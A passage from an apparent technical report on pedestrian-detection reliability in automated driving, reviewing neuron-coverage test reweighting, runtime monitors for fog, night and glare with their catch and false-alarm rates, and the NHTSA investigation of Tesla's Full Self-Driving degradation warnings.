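The method also assumes that the chosen neurons reflect every change that matters. It compares neurons one at a time, so it can overlook a change in how conditions combine. Suppose one neuron responds to darkness and another to rain. A test set of half dry days and half rainy nights gives both neurons the same counts as driving that is half rainy days and half dry nights. The method would remove nothing, although the two sets have no scenario in common. Other neurons might respond to the combination, but this isn't guaranteed. And if fog hides a pedestrian so completely that the neurons react as they would to an empty road, the counts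 will not reflect the pedestrian.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, not on driving. They built a test set in which the digits 7, 8 and 9 each made up about 20%, and a set of 5,300 "operational" images in which these digits were much rarer. With 20 neurons near the output and a tolerance of one percentage point, the solver usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop. In most experiments, reshaping the test set brought its mix of digits closer to the operational mix. They take this as a sign that the performance estimate would improve too, but they don't report how far the estimated accuracy was from the true accuracy. The method is therefore a reasonable way to detect a change in the mix, but there is no evidence yet that it can support a safety limit.

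### Detecting degraded conditions while driving

A fleet-wide estimate comes too late for a car entering fog, so the car needs a monitor that detects, image by image, when its network is likely to fail. The network's confidence is a poor indicator of this. In *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023), rotating handwritten digits by up to 90 degrees reduced a classifier's performance by more than 90% but its confidence by only 14%.

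They instead run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the outputs disagree. For a segmentation network trained on daytime or clear images, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.77 at night, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. The monitor can therefore usually rank a worse image below a better one, but the correlations don't show how large the error is. A developer would still have to find out which level of disagreement corresponds to an unacceptable miss rate.

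In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) monitor the image instead of the network. They calculate 12 image properties, including brightness, contrast and sharpness, and train a small second network to estimate how typical the combination is of the training images. The less typical the image, the lower the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. This allows more false detections in poor images so that the car misses fewer people.

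With a YOLO detector, average recall per image rose from 0.428 to 0.474, and average precision per image fell from 0.996 to 0.984. With DETR, recall rose from 0.605 to 0.627 and precision fell from 0.366 to 0.349. The gains are small, and YOLO still missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average image. A lower threshold also can't recover a pedestrian the detector proposes no box for.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising poor images. The comparison detector always used a threshold of 0.7, whereas the monitored one used 0.5 for an image of roughly median quality, so more than half of ordinary images also got a threshold below 0.7. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have been a fairer comparison. Kees and colleagues show that their quality measure responds to noise, blur, darkness and three other disturbances, but they do not report the monitor's rate of false alarms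 or missed warnings.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, give figures for calculating such rates. Their monitor learns readable rules that link weather, road type, time of day and image quality to missed objects. They trained it on BDD100K images and the output of a YOLO detector, and it sorted the conditions into ten groups. The detector was unreliable in two of them. A typical image in one group was a very dark, low-contrast view of a city street on a clear night, and a typical image in the other was an overcast city street in daytime. They excluded both groups from the ODD, then tested how well several monitors caught the remaining misses.

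For each monitor, the table shows the share of images with a miss that it flagged and the share of images without a miss that it flagged by mistake. A hazardous miss means failing to detect a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Any miss: caught | Any miss: false alarms | Hazardous miss: caught | Hazardous miss: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 51% | 39% | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 40% | 38% | 39% |
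| Decision tree | 47% | 35% | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% | 85% | 77% |
| Readable rules | 4% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

None of the monitors is clearly better than guessing. The monitor with readable rules rarely interrupts the drive, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. The neural network monitor caught 85% of them, but it also flagged 77% of the other images, which would make the car almost unusable.

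Salvi and colleagues attribute their monitor's small benefit to having already excluded the bad conditions, which left it little to catch. That may be true of hazardous misses, since the published rates imply only about a dozen, but the detector still missed something in more than 40% of the images. The rates are also slightly uncertain, because the published figures imply different total shares of misses for different monitors, which suggests that Salvi and colleagues didn't score every monitor on the same images.

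The readable rules therefore seem more useful for defining an ODD than for protecting a car within it. A developer who relies on a monitor to catch failures should treat it like any other sensor in the risk formula and measure the share of dangerous misses it catches in each scenario.

### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

The US investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system concerns a monitor of this kind. The system relies only on cameras and requires driver supervision. Its degradation detection software is supposed to warn the driver when poor visibility impairs the cameras.

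According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the case in October 2024, after a 2021 Model Y with the system engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The case also covered three other crashes from the start. Tesla later updated the degradation detection, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes now under review, and it would not necessarily have prevented those three. By March 2026, the case had reached engineering analysis, which Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026) describes as usually the last stage before a recall.

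According to NHTSA's findings, as quoted by Jalopnik, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave no warning of poor visibility "until immediately before the crash occurred". In the risk formula, the driver is the control that should catch the network's misses, and a late warning removes most of that protection. A car at 100 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop if the driver reacts in one second and the car then brakes at 7 m/s². An alert driver would therefore need the warning at least three seconds before impact to avoid a stationary obstacle, and a less attentive driver would need longer.

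To calculate a failure rate for reduced visibility from the nine crashes, NHTSA would need to know how many hours or miles the cars drove with the system engaged in fog, glare and dust. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. A manufacturer that doesn't label its field data by visibility can't calculate how much its system's performance degrades in these conditions.

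The investigation was still open in July 2026. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, 快科技 reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account based on Electrek's reporting. NHTSA asked for test records, data and correspondence related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". It is also investigating a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. After an engineering analysis, NHTSA either closes the case or seeks a recall.
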